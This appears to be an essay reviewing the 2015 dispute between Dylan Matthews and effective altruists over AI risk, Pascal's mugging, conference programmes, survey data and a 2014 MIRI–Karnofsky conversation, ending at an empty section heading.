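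Nick Bostrom's estimate was far larger. He thought the future could hold 10⁵² lives (a 1 followed by 52 zeros) of 100 years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers. He then supposed that this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to cut the risk of extinction by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point".

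The sum takes three steps:

- A 1% chance of 10⁵² lives is worth 10⁵⁰ lives on average.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰.
- Multiplying the two gives 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Matthews quoted Bostrom's answer, "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰ lives, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. Matthews also made a mistake when he paraphrased the result as saving "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, which would be only about 101 billion lives.

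Neither mistake affects the argument, since even 101 billion is many times the number of people alive. But it is a little alarming that a sum can lose ten zeros and feel the same to read. Anyone using numbers like these has to rely entirely on the arithmetic and the guesses behind it.

The sum also assumes that future lives count. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, replied that they don't have to count equally. If each of the next dozen generations mattered only 10% as much as people alive now, together they would still matter more than the present generation (12 × 10% is 120%). This addresses the objection that future lives count for less, but not the view that nobody is worse off if future people are never born, which a reader had defended at length under Muehlhauser's post in 2013.

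### The wizard and the mugger

When Matthews doubted that anyone could do much about AI, the usual answer was that 10⁵² people were at stake, so even a "very, very, very small" chance of reducing the risk beat anything a poverty charity could do. He replied that this logic could "defend just about anything". In the passage reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), he imagined a wizard who offers to save humanity from extinction with a spell that costs $10. By that logic, you should pay even if you put the chance that the wizard is right at 0.00000000000000001%, because Matthews calculated that you would save 10³² lives on average.

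Should a tiny probability of an enormous payoff dictate what you do? Philosophers call this puzzle Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and named it. In his version, described in the EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times what is in it. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that he will, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly still refuses, because the man probably doesn't have that much and the bigger promise is harder to believe.

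The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and will keep any promise he makes. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he would give up. He can't find a flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

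Pascal's original wager, about whether to believe in God, involves an infinite reward, so a sceptic can blame the strange result on infinity. The mugger promises a finite reward, so that objection doesn't apply.

Matthews was right that the reasoning could justify almost anything, because almost any action has some minute chance of affecting whether humanity survives. A bed net might save a child who grows up to stop a pandemic. If the calculation includes 10⁵² lives, buying the net also has a gigantic expected value, and so does paying the wizard. Choosing between them would require comparing minute probabilities that nobody knows.

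The mugger, though, picks his number to overcome Pascal's doubts, so the size of the promise is itself a reason to distrust him. Bostrom's number is large partly because the universe is large, so its size isn't suspicious in the same way. His estimate also depends on technology that may never exist, which is presumably why he gave it only a 1% chance.

### Did anyone really argue like this?

Carey objected that MIRI had rejected such arguments years before, and that Yudkowsky had presented the mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice.

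Yudkowsky's other writing supports this. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that people who stake their lives on odds of 1 in 10,000, however big the prize, are "almost certainly doomed in practice", unless the odds are better than they look. His example was Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, who had to persuade Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a commenter speaking for MIRI promised to disown an argument in a video they had not yet watched if the argument put Friendly AI's chance of saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less.

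Matthews, however, had reported what people at the conference told him and had not accused MIRI of using the argument. Another attendee commented under Carey's post that they had heard the same thing, and Carey allowed that it would have been fair to call it "a bit awkward" that people were still making arguments of this kind. Bostrom's calculation has the same form, although he seems to have been illustrating how small a reduction in risk would be worth having, not estimating what anyone could achieve. Matthews was therefore right about some of the attendees, though the best-known AI risk organisation did not rely on the argument, as his critics said.

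Philosophers have continued to take the problem seriously. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), the mugger returns and uses research on existential risk to exploit Pascal.

### How small are the chances?

Carey mainly replied that the case for AI research doesn't depend on the mugger's logic, because the probabilities are not tiny. Matthews had doubted whether AI as capable as people was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over them. He had also asked whether AI might stay a tool with no aims of its own, and what "friendly" could mean for a machine.

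Carey answered that the median AI researcher put even odds on human-level AI arriving between 2035 and 2050. He argued that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, and that a superintelligence might get power by trading, hacking or controlling military drones. Even if AI were only a tool, he argued, one that powerful would let one person rule everyone else. He said MIRI had worked on the meaning of friendliness before and would probably return to it. He concluded that if Matthews was merely unsure about these things, his guesses should be nearer 50% than 10⁻⁵⁰.

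A commenter pointed out that past predictions about AI had been wildly inaccurate. Carey's side admitted that the surveys were unreliable but said there was little better to go on. A bigger problem is that the two men were estimating different things. Fifty per cent may be a reasonable guess at the chance that human-level AI is possible, but Matthews's tiny numbers were the chance that a $1,000 donation to MIRI would prevent extinction. Even if AI were certain to arrive and extremely dangerous, $1,000 might make almost no difference to the danger.

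People still confuse the size of the danger with how much a donation would reduce it. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years, gave answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%, and sometimes 99%. Those probabilities are far higher than one in a sextillion, but they are estimates of the danger, and a person deciding where to give money also needs to know how much the money would reduce it.

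Carey took a better argument from Rob Wiblin. Like Bostrom, Wiblin made the comparison with volunteering for an American presidential campaign, but he put numbers on it. By his estimate, a volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result. Wiblin had never heard anyone dismiss volunteering simply because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may say that the candidates are too similar to be worth the trouble. If the better president were worth $1,000 (an invented figure) to each of 300 million Americans, volunteering would be worth $30,000 to the country on average, even at odds of 1 in 10 million.

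If a career in AI safety had the same 1 in 10 million chance of preventing extinction, it would save about 800 of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. That would be an excellent career even if future people counted for nothing, so someone can put AI first without relying on the possibility of 10⁵² future people.

It is hard to know whether the chance is anywhere near 1 in 10 million. When the commenter asked for evidence that people could change the outcome, the reply called this question "harder". It mentioned Bostrom's book, donations from eccentric billionaires, and meetings with officials in Britain and Germany, but conceded that none of this "yet shows the path to friendly AI".

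### The tornado and the lottery ticket

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, focused his reply on the tiny probabilities Matthews had used. Matthews had written that the probabilities in these arguments were "literally just made up". Giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 10⁻¹⁷ and save 10³⁵ lives, or it might cut the risk by 10⁻⁶⁶ (by Alexander's count of the zeros) and save less than a trillionth of one life. Matthews had no faith that anyone could tell which was right.

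Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, answered that people could tell, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". To show how small that number is, he described a researcher who is about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence. A tornado sucks the researcher into the sky, a meteorite knocks him onto a roof, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper lands on his corpse, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that he has won the lottery for the second week running.

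Alexander gave each event a rough probability:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tornado, in any given second | 10⁻¹² |
| Meteorite | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Terrorist bomb | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Trump against Sanders | 10⁻⁴ |
| A tied election | 10⁻² |
| Two lottery wins | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| All of them together | 10⁻⁶⁵ |

Anyone who thinks a donation has a 10⁻⁶⁶ chance of working must therefore think this whole story is ten times more likely. In hindsight, 1 in 10,000 was much too low, since Trump won the Republican nomination the next year and Sanders came second in the Democratic contest. That error is a small warning about how badly people judge unlikely events, but it doesn't make Matthews's number reasonable. Even at 1 in 10, the probability of the whole story would be 10⁻⁶².

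Alexander also defended using made-up numbers when the conclusion would survive large errors in them. He took an example from 80,000 Hours. An average doctor saves about 4 years of healthy life annually by treating patients. If she earns $150,000 and gives away 10%, her $15,000 could buy about 300 years of healthy life. Even if the estimate for treating patients were fifty times too low, the donation would still do more good. He thought Bostrom's argument was similarly robust, and that only an implausibly small probability would defeat it.

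He was right about that. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a donation saves more than one life on average if it cuts the risk by more than 10⁻⁵⁰, and nobody has a good reason to think that a serious attempt to help has less chance than that. But this assumes that the donation makes things better. Suppose $1,000 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe and the same chance of causing one. Neither probability is absurdly small, but on average the donation achieves nothing. If the chance of harm is slightly larger, the donation does enormous harm on average. The doctor's case doesn't have this problem, because bed nets are very unlikely to spread malaria.

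Alexander's other example, a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, is safer in this respect. Scientists can estimate the yearly chance of an impact quite well, and it is vastly greater than 10⁻⁶⁶. Watching for asteroids is also very unlikely to cause one to hit. Someone who thinks AI research is hopeless still has to decide what to do about asteroids, so Matthews's scepticism about AI didn't rule out existential risk as a cause.

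### Could the research make things worse?

Matthews had himself raised the possibility of harm. He found it hard to think of any way to tackle the problem except more AI research, which might increase the danger.

Carey thought this overlooked much of what people were doing. Some were talking to politicians, bringing researchers together or forecasting when the technology would arrive. Those doing technical work wanted safety to advance faster than capability. If one plan looked dangerous, they could choose another, and Carey thought it would be odd if every available plan made an apocalypse more likely.

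That is a good answer to the claim that nothing useful could be done. It is less reassuring about what people would actually do, because warning about a powerful technology can also make others want to build it. The attendee who commented on Carey's post mentioned this possibility in passing in 2015.

The objection came up again in 2026 in an EA Forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews's article looking back on the conference. One participant thought the strongest criticism of AI safety was that its early supporters might have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and go faster, for example by introducing DeepMind's founders to each other and helping to get OpenAI started. The participant called this plausible but hadn't studied the history closely enough to decide. Another mentioned that Paul Christiano had considered whether his own work on training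 AI systems with human feedback had sped up AI development. Matthews's objection was only a suspicion in 2015, but it has since become a serious argument that nobody has settled.

### Did computer scientists flatter themselves?

Matthews wrote, "at the risk of overgeneralizing", that computer scientists had persuaded one another that their own subject was the way to save the world. He blamed the movement's narrow membership for "very real intellectual blinders".

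Carey complained that critics called people worried about AI uninformed if they were not computer scientists and self-serving if they were. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe instead, that Bostrom had started as a philosopher, and that Stuart Russell was an AI professor who had become concerned during a sabbatical.

A few months later, *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves that the best way to* went further. It said the early believers in AI risk had mostly been mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, while computer scientists had been relatively hard to convince. Its author had been studying genetics and economics. It added that the belief wasn't especially flattering. Many people who accepted it felt anxious and useless, because there was no clear solution and they didn't think they were qualified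 to find one. Most of them had already thought they could do a lot of good by working on poverty or factory farming.

The writer also asked what we would think if the people most worried about AI were chefs and musicians. Their worry would be free of professional bias, but it would hardly be more convincing. Experts are often the first to see a danger in their own field, as physicists were with nuclear weapons. Someone who distrusts both experts and outsiders can't be persuaded by anyone.

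These replies refute the idea that AI risk must be a mistake because programmers believe it. They are weaker against the milder charge that a room full of programmers will find an argument about computers more interesting than one about malaria, because the history of the early believers doesn't explain why the crowd at Google in 2015 agreed with them. One reader did point out that computer scientists who wanted money and glory would have done better to take jobs in industry and give away part of their pay, which the movement already encouraged.

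Matthews's critics barely disputed that the movement lacked diversity. CEA staff accepted that it should improve and said they employed someone full time to work on inclusion. They also found some truth in his complaint that effective altruists were self-congratulatory.

### Was there room for both causes?

Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA answered the "rounding error" remark. They said that dismissing the suffering of poor people was indefensible, and that helping them now mattered even to someone who also wanted to protect future generations. They added that less hunger and disease would make societies better educated and more productive, with lasting benefits. They considered those focused on AI a minority. The movement, they said, had always involved asking which problems to work on as well as how to solve them, and people would naturally reach different answers.

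This clearly rejected the attitude but didn't refute the arithmetic. If 10³⁰ lives really depend on a minute reduction in risk, everyone now living in poverty is a rounding error in that sum, however callous it is to say so. To avoid that conclusion, you have to either deny that the sum alone should settle the matter or show that fighting poverty also protects the future. Hutchinson and her colleague suggested the second but did not estimate the size of the effect.

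A commenter under Carey's post thought the problem went well beyond a few tactless remarks. The commenter wrote that effective altruists really were marginalising poverty, and that they often featured it prominently in their publicity to recruit people whom they could later steer towards existential risk. Another member, Sasha Cooper, had noticed that people committed to fighting poverty often seemed to be regarded as "incomplete or fledgling EAs".

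The commenter preferred poverty charities and had missed the conference because of a visa problem. Outsiders could not check the accusation about recruitment because the commenter chose not to name the organisations involved. But the description of the attitude matches what Matthews heard at Google. Although CEA could say that such contempt was wrong, it had no evidence that the attitude was rare.

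Jeff Kaufman, who gave priority to poverty, defended the AI people anyway. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (Kaufman, 2015), he said he thought they were mistaken but not obviously so. The disagreement depended on hard questions, such as whether it matters morally to bring more people into existence, and whether researchers can make progress on a problem when they get little feedback.

He then asked what people who gave to AI charities would have done if they had never come across effective altruism. He thought most would have spent the money on themselves. A few donors switched from Oxfam to MIRI, but far more people joined the movement and began giving much more to poverty charities. So even someone who thought AI research was a complete waste should want the movement to grow.

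Kaufman's answer seems plausible, although he gave no figures. It also depends on newcomers continuing to choose global poverty as their cause. Matthews was worried about where the movement was going, and if AI came to define it, fewer people who cared about malaria might join.

He also worried about growth. Effective altruists were fond of "meta" work such as recruiting, but he wrote that at some point "you have to stop being meta". Otherwise the movement would become very good at expanding but not necessarily at helping anyone. Neither Carey nor Alexander responded to this. Kaufman's argument that growth is worthwhile if the new members give to good causes is relevant, but it doesn't establish when meta work should stop.

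Alexander thought Matthews was inconsistent. Matthews cared a great deal about animals, and a critic could easily tell him to stop talking about chickens while human families were struggling on the minimum wage. If effective altruists dismissed every conclusion that sounded strange, Alexander argued, the movement would lose its purpose. But he admitted that he gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk and couldn't justify giving so little, calling it a "sanity-preserving exception". He also agreed that existential risk was not the best public face for effective altruism.

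### Matthews changed his mind

In 2026, Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he recalled meeting Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris at the conference, when he hadn't heard of any of them. All three went on to do influential work on AI. At the time he had thought that betting a career on AI was a bad idea, but he now thought the bet had paid off more than he could have imagined.

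He tried to work out why he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were so important, governments, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or less interested in trying. He had also been prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people had seemed too big a leap. He still thought long chains of speculation were usually unreliable, although this one had worked "shockingly well".

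It was a generous admission, and he had some reason to sympathise with the people he had criticised, because by then he worked for the renamed Open Philanthropy, which had helped to pay for AI safety research as early as 2015. He said that his mistake had been to dismiss the possibility that AI would prove hugely important, not to disagree with any particular person's view of how dangerous it was. He did not take back what he had written about the wizard, the movement's membership or people who called poverty a rounding error.

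The rapid progress of AI suggests that Carey was right that the chance of powerful AI had never been tiny, but it doesn't make Pascal's mugging a better argument. Readers who discussed Matthews's article on the EA Forum disagreed about whether the people who worried about AI early have made it safer. One doubted that AI safety work had made much difference, since companies would have wanted reliable products anyway. Another agreed with Matthews that being right about the pace of AI was impressive even if the safety work had achieved nothing.

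## How much do programmes and attendance show about AI risk's rise?

*Figure/Ground Illusions*, a further reply to Matthews by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, discusses the claim that the Google conference "was dominated by talk of existential risks". Whether that was true depends on what "dominated" means. AI could have filled most of the programme, had the best slots, or been what most of the guests cared about. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a conference could give AI one session in thirty, put Elon Musk in it, and have an audience that mostly donates to malaria charities.

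The 2015 schedule is the only one that survives in enough detail to estimate AI's share of the sessions. Several headline speakers are known from 2013 and 2015, but only Peter Thiel is known from 2014. Nobody seems to have asked attendees at any of the meetings which cause they put first, and the nearest substitute is a 2014 survey of the whole movement.

### What counts as an AI session

AI's share of the 2013 summit would be an eighth if counted by organisations, since MIRI was one of the eight that Morgan heard introduce themselves, but zero if counted by days, since no day was devoted to AI. Rationality training took up much of three of the seven days. A very broad count could include that training under AI, because CFAR had taken over MIRI's work on rationality. AI would then have had two of the eight organisations and three of the seven days.

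It is fairer to count sessions by subject than by who gave them. Steve Omohundro's talk in Oakland was about AI, so it counts, while CFAR's class on procrastination doesn't. Three of the four talks MIRI gave in 2014 also count, because they were about AI or MIRI's work on it. The fourth, Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk on caring about distant people, doesn't count, and neither does his 2015 session on communicating complex concepts.

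Some talks are still hard to classify. *Niel Bowerman*, the summary of a Melbourne talk on existential risk, mentions both pandemics and superintelligence, but not how long Bowerman spent on each. Keeping sessions on AI separate from sessions on existential risk in general is therefore better.

### The three years compared

This is what the rule gives for each year's meetings in the Bay Area:

| | 2013 summit | 2014 retreat and summit | 2015 Google conference |
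|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | About 75 (other counts start at 60) | 175 expected at the summit; final count and retreat numbers unknown | Over 400 |
| Organisations | 8 introduced themselves, 1 of them working on existential risk | 9 advertised, 2 of them working on existential risk | 8 gave updates, 3 of them working on existential risk |
| Known sessions on AI | Omohundro's talk, and possibly one by MIRI | 3 MIRI talks; subject of MIRI's panel unknown | The superintelligence panel |
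| Other known sessions on existential risk | None known | None known | Bostrom's keynote and a panel on making a difference |
| All sessions | Unknown | Unknown | About 30 |
| Headline speakers | Peter Singer, Thiel, Holden Karnofsky, probably Jaan Tallinn | Thiel; any others unknown | Musk, Nick Bostrom, Jacquelline Fuller, William MacAskill |
| Format | A week in a shared house | A residential retreat, then a weekend conference | A three-day conference |

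Attention to AI very probably didn't peak in 2014 and then decline, even though the known sessions alone suggest it did. The three AI talks from 2014 are on record because MIRI posted its slides. Nobody knows how many talks there were in total, and three would be a lot out of 20 but very few out of 100.

The mix of organisations is the best sign of a rise. *EA Global Videos* lists eight groups that gave updates at Google: GiveWell, the Open Philanthropy Project, The Life You Can Save, MIRI, the Global Priorities Project, GiveDirectly, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Three worked mainly on poverty and three on existential risk. In the 2013 and 2014 lists, poverty groups outnumbered existential risk groups two to one.

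That is a real change, but the numbers are very small. Replacing a single poverty group with an existential risk group would move the share by more than ten percentage points. The lists also had different purposes, since one came from a round of introductions, another from an advertisement and the last from a session of updates. The Future of Life Institute was only founded in 2014, so its appearance shows that more people were working on AI risk, but not that attendees had changed their minds about malaria.

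Attendance grew more than fivefold in two years, which could have made AI risk seem more popular even if the share of guests who prioritised it had stayed the same. If one guest in five put AI first every year (an invented share), that would be 15 people in the Oakland house and 80 at Google. A visitor in 2015 could have spent the whole weekend talking only to people who put AI first.

### Did existential risk dominate the Google conference?

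Alexander hadn't attended, but he looked at the programme. Out of roughly thirty events, he found one explicitly about AI and two more about existential risk in general, together about a tenth of the total. In Melbourne he found only one relevant item, and there was also one talk on Christianity and effective altruism.

No full copy of that programme seems to have survived, so the recordings are the only check on his count. On 28 August 2015, EA Global (2015) posted 42 of them, from both Google and Melbourne, to the EA Forum, including *Hilary Greaves, Peter Singer, David Pearce, & Justin Oakley*, the Melbourne panel on philosophy. None of the titles mentions AI. Bostrom's and Bowerman's talks are both titled "Astronomical stakes", so existential risk makes up about 5% of the recordings.

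This is too low, because the panels on superintelligence and on making a difference to existential risk are missing. Four talks are also missing, since the numbered titles include "Animal advocacy" I and III but no II, and have similar gaps for entrepreneurship, community and policy change. Adding these, along with the updates and a panel on funding that appear only in *EA Global Videos*, brings the total to about 50 sessions, 4 of them (8%) on existential risk. That is close to Alexander's figure, so his count looks sound.

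However, 8% sounds smaller than it was, because most sessions weren't about any single cause. They covered such things as running a local chapter, the nature of altruism and how to succeed at EA Global. By title, five recordings were about poverty and three about animals, or four with the missing "Animal advocacy II". Existential risk also had four. It therefore had about as many sessions as either of the movement's more familiar causes. (Titles are a rough guide. Karnofsky's talk on the Open Philanthropy Project may have covered all three.)

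Existential risk was much better represented in the prominent sessions. MacAskill opened and closed the conference, Fuller and Bostrom gave keynotes, and the AI panel got the most publicity. Two of those five sessions were about AI or existential risk.

A big session also reaches more people than a small one. If all 400 guests went to those five and each of the other 25 sessions drew 80 people, total attendance over the weekend would be 4,000. Bostrom's session, the AI panel and the smaller panel on existential risk would account for 880 of that. On these invented figures, existential risk had 10% of the sessions but 22% of the attendance. That is still far from dominance, but a guest would have noticed existential risk much more than the programme suggests.

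Matthews, though, had written about "talk", which session counts don't measure, and many guests skipped sessions to chat. In 2026, he wrote that most of his conversations with attendees had been about AI risk. AI was only one of many subjects in the HuffPost contributor's account. She met Yudkowsky and people from the Future of Humanity Institute, but also a former street musician who had worked at a hedge fund, a man from Switzerland whose organisation got poker players to donate 2% of their winnings, and a researcher on ageing. Both accounts of the same crowd of 400 could be true. Matthews was surprised by the AI enthusiasts and probably asked them more questions.

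### A fair share that looks like dominance

Alexander's title refers to pictures such as the vase that is also two faces, where what stands out depends on what you take to be the background. He began with the idea that people used to having everything their own way feel oppressed when they get only 99% of it. He thought something similar happens to popular causes. Because people almost everywhere else ignored AI risk completely, visitors thought it had taken over when effective altruists gave it equal standing with other causes.

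Alexander made the same point about money. By his estimate, the world spent about $50 billion a year fighting global poverty and less than $5 million reducing AI risk. When someone at the conference told Matthews to give everything to AI, they may have meant only that AI should get more than a ten-thousandth of the total. Alexander also bet that more than a tenth of all living AI risk researchers had been to a friend's weekly dinner party, where the table seated six.

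This is a good defence of the people who made such remarks, but Matthews was worried about the movement, not the world. Effective altruists had sent $28 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2014. Another $5 million for AI risk would be about 15% of the combined total. Someone who had joined the movement to fight malaria could reasonably care about that share, however little the rest of the world spent on AI risk.

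Jiro, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, made the better objection that "taking over" describes a process. A cause can be taking over while its share is still small, as long as that share keeps growing. Jiro added that people also judge a share against what they expect. If a quarter of doctors believed in homeopathy, many people would say it was taking over medicine.

Alexander replied that AI's share of the movement was probably falling. Around 2010, he said, a large part of the movement had come from LessWrong, but it had since attracted many other people. He admitted that he had only impressions to go on. These were no better documented than Matthews's, although Alexander had followed the movement for longer.

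Carl Shulman pointed out in the same discussion that Giving What We Can still recommended only poverty charities. The Open Philanthropy Project had put $1 million into the Future of Life Institute's grants for AI research, but it had just given $25 million to GiveDirectly. Shulman thought there was more interest around CEA in global catastrophic risks, and "perhaps" more people interested in AI at the movement's events. He attributed much of the change to Bostrom's book and to endorsements from well-known outsiders such as Bill Gates and Musk. On this account, AI was gaining standing but had not yet drawn much money away from work on poverty.

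Another commenter warned that a change in AI's share is harder to measure than the share in a single year. If each year's estimate could be five percentage points too high or too low, the estimated change between two years could be off by ten points. A real rise from 8% to 15% could then look like no rise.

### What the 2014 survey found

Alexander also relied on *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, who collected answers online from May to early October 2014. Of the 2,408 people who opened the questionnaire, 1,146 said whether they were effective altruists, and the 813 who said yes made up the sample. Respondents could support as many of ten causes as they liked.

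| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 579 | 71% |
| Metacharity (helping other charities or donors do more good) | 422 | 52% |
| Rationality | 411 | 51% |
| Cause prioritisation | 345 | 42% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |
| Other concerns about the far future | 233 | 29% |

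Alexander reported that AI risk came fifth, existential risk seventh and the far future last. This ranking is correct but a little misleading, because the questionnaire split one group of concerns into three. Hurford and colleagues found that 441 people, 54% of the sample, supported at least one of the three. AI risk alone had more supporters than animal causes did. AI risk was already an ordinary concern among effective altruists a year before the Google conference.

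However, the average respondent supported more than four of the ten causes, so many of those 332 people may have cared more about poverty. Donations look like a better test of which causes people put first. Alexander cited 211 donors to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which made MIRI the fourth most popular charity, after three that fought poverty.

But the donation figures are inconsistent. The numbers of donors to each charity add up to 764. Hurford and colleagues also wrote that only 213 people had given to any charity, 95 of them to two or more and just 6 to five or more. With that pattern of giving, the total could be at most about 510. Either one set of figures is wrong or the two sets measure different things. The order of the charities is probably right, but the exact gap between malaria and MIRI is uncertain.

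The survey's sample is another problem. Alexander thought the survey "massively overestimates" concern about AI, because only AI risk sites had publicised it well. It went out on LessWrong and to the mailing lists of MIRI, Leverage, CFAR's alumni and the 2013 summit, while GiveWell and CEA didn't distribute it. But Animal Charity Evaluators, many Facebook groups and Alexander's own blog also shared it.

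Hurford and colleagues checked whether support for existential risk as a cause varied with how people had reached the survey. Support was 45.5% among people who came through LessWrong, 40% among those from the main effective altruism Facebook group and 33.9% among those the team contacted personally. The team marked the difference as highly significant in one place and denied it in another. They also wrote to 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group. Only 28 replied, but 39.3% of them supported existential risk, almost the same share as among the other Facebook respondents.

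LessWrong readers therefore raised the figures somewhat, but not enough to justify the word "massively". The people the survey missed might have changed the figures more. Giving What We Can had 644 members, most of whom had pledged a tenth of their income, but only 72 respondents reported giving that much. The group recommended only poverty charities, so more answers from its members would probably have lowered AI's share.

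One survey can't show a trend, and most of the publicity for AI risk came after this one. Musk gave his $10 million three months after the survey closed.

### Who chose the speakers, the guests and the stories

The AI panel's prominence was partly a publicity decision. Effective Altruism Outreach, which ran the conference for CEA, wanted the movement to be so well known that anyone hosting a media discussion of charity would feel obliged to include an "effective altruism perspective". Musk was ideal for that purpose. Before the conference, HuffPost UK's *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ* put him in the headline and called it ironic that he would speak at Google, given his fears about what its co-founder Larry Page might build.

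Alexander thought the panel got special billing mainly because Musk and other impressive people were on it. He is probably right, since organisers would have made just as much fuss about an equally famous person who wanted to talk about malaria. Still, AI risk now had a celebrity speaking about it, which it apparently hadn't in 2013. The headline slots are therefore good evidence of AI's new standing outside the movement, but poor evidence of what members thought.

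The guests weren't a random sample of members either. The organisers set a fixed share of newcomers, and MIRI had announced Musk's appearance to its readers while applications were still open. Some people may have come for the AI panel and discovered effective altruism that way. Nobody published the applicants' favourite causes, so it is impossible to tell whether the selection raised or lowered the share of guests who favoured AI risk.

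Location probably did the most to favour AI. All the meetings in the comparison took place in the Bay Area, the home of MIRI and CFAR. Of the 590 people in the 2014 survey who named their city, only 49 (8%) lived there. They were the largest single group, but London and Oxford together had 70. Many guests travelled to California, but the events easiest for AI enthusiasts to attend are also the best documented.

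The 2015 meetings elsewhere might have corrected for this. Melbourne had a single talk on existential risk, which suggests that AI mattered less outside California. Alterman named two headliners for Oxford, one of them Tallinn, but two are too few to show much.

Finally, the people who described these events had their own interests. Morgan wrote for a poverty charity, and MIRI wrote for its supporters. The HuffPost contributor was an enthusiast writing on a platform where people posted without an editor. She thanked Issa Rice, who compiled the main timeline of the movement, for comments on her drafts, so her account and the timeline aren't fully independent. Matthews was a critic. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, he called the AI panel the conference's "most hyped event", and the HuffPost contributor called it the centrepiece. Their agreement on this point is more believable because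 they disagreed about almost everything else.

Matthews had been free to report whatever he heard at Google. By his account, the organisers changed that rule for every later conference because of his article, so no journalist could return the next year on the same terms to compare how much people talked about AI.

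## What came of the meetings?

Few people have said publicly what they did differently because of one of these events. When a participant credits a meeting with a hire or a change of mind, that is good evidence that the meeting had an effect. A plausible account of how a meeting could have led to a later outcome is weaker evidence, and timing alone is hardly evidence at all.

The best-documented trace of the 2013 summit is a conversation six months later. On 16 January 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell to ask his views on existential risk. Yudkowsky said at the start that most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject came from the summit, where Karnofsky had given a keynote. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) contains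 the full transcript.

Near the end, Yudkowsky recalled Karnofsky answering a question at the summit in Oakland by saying something to the effect that astronomical stakes could be an excuse not to evaluate charities like the Against Malaria Foundation. Karnofsky confirmed it. Yudkowsky said he had been "rather shocked" at the time and now had a better idea of why someone would say it.

It probably didn't cause the conversation, though. According to MIRI (2014), the same people had already met in October 2013, along with two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic). Karnofsky called that meeting. He explained in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why.

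### Is extinction a special kind of catastrophe?

Karnofsky began by drawing a graph of living standards and human control over the environment. The line stayed flat for most of history and shot up after the Industrial Revolution. For the sake of argument, he accepted that the future could contain an enormous number of lives if people settled other stars. He drew another line far above the present peak to show how far humanity still had to go.

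Any disaster that reversed this growth would then be terrible, and Karnofsky didn't think it mattered much whether the disaster killed everyone. Nobody really understands why growth took off, so survivors might never manage it again. He drew pie charts for bioterrorism and climate change, each with a large slice for disasters that people survive and a sliver for extinction. Because so much of this was guesswork, he thought it silly to treat extinction as a separate subject.

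Yudkowsky accepted the charts but objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of permanently ruining the future is 90 times as important as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic. Muehlhauser thought the distinction affected how people should spend their time. GiveWell had been making brief studies of global catastrophic risks, and Muehlhauser thought it had picked ones that clearly didn't matter much to the far future.

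Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "existential risk." According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Karnofsky had taken the term to mean events that wipe out humanity more or less at once, while the other two also included a slow decline from which humanity never recovers. Once they had cleared this up, they found they agreed about climate change. Both sides thought the far future depended mainly on the small chance of a collapse with no recovery, and Karnofsky said that extreme outcomes were why GiveWell was interested in geoengineering.

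### Ordinary growth or a sudden break?

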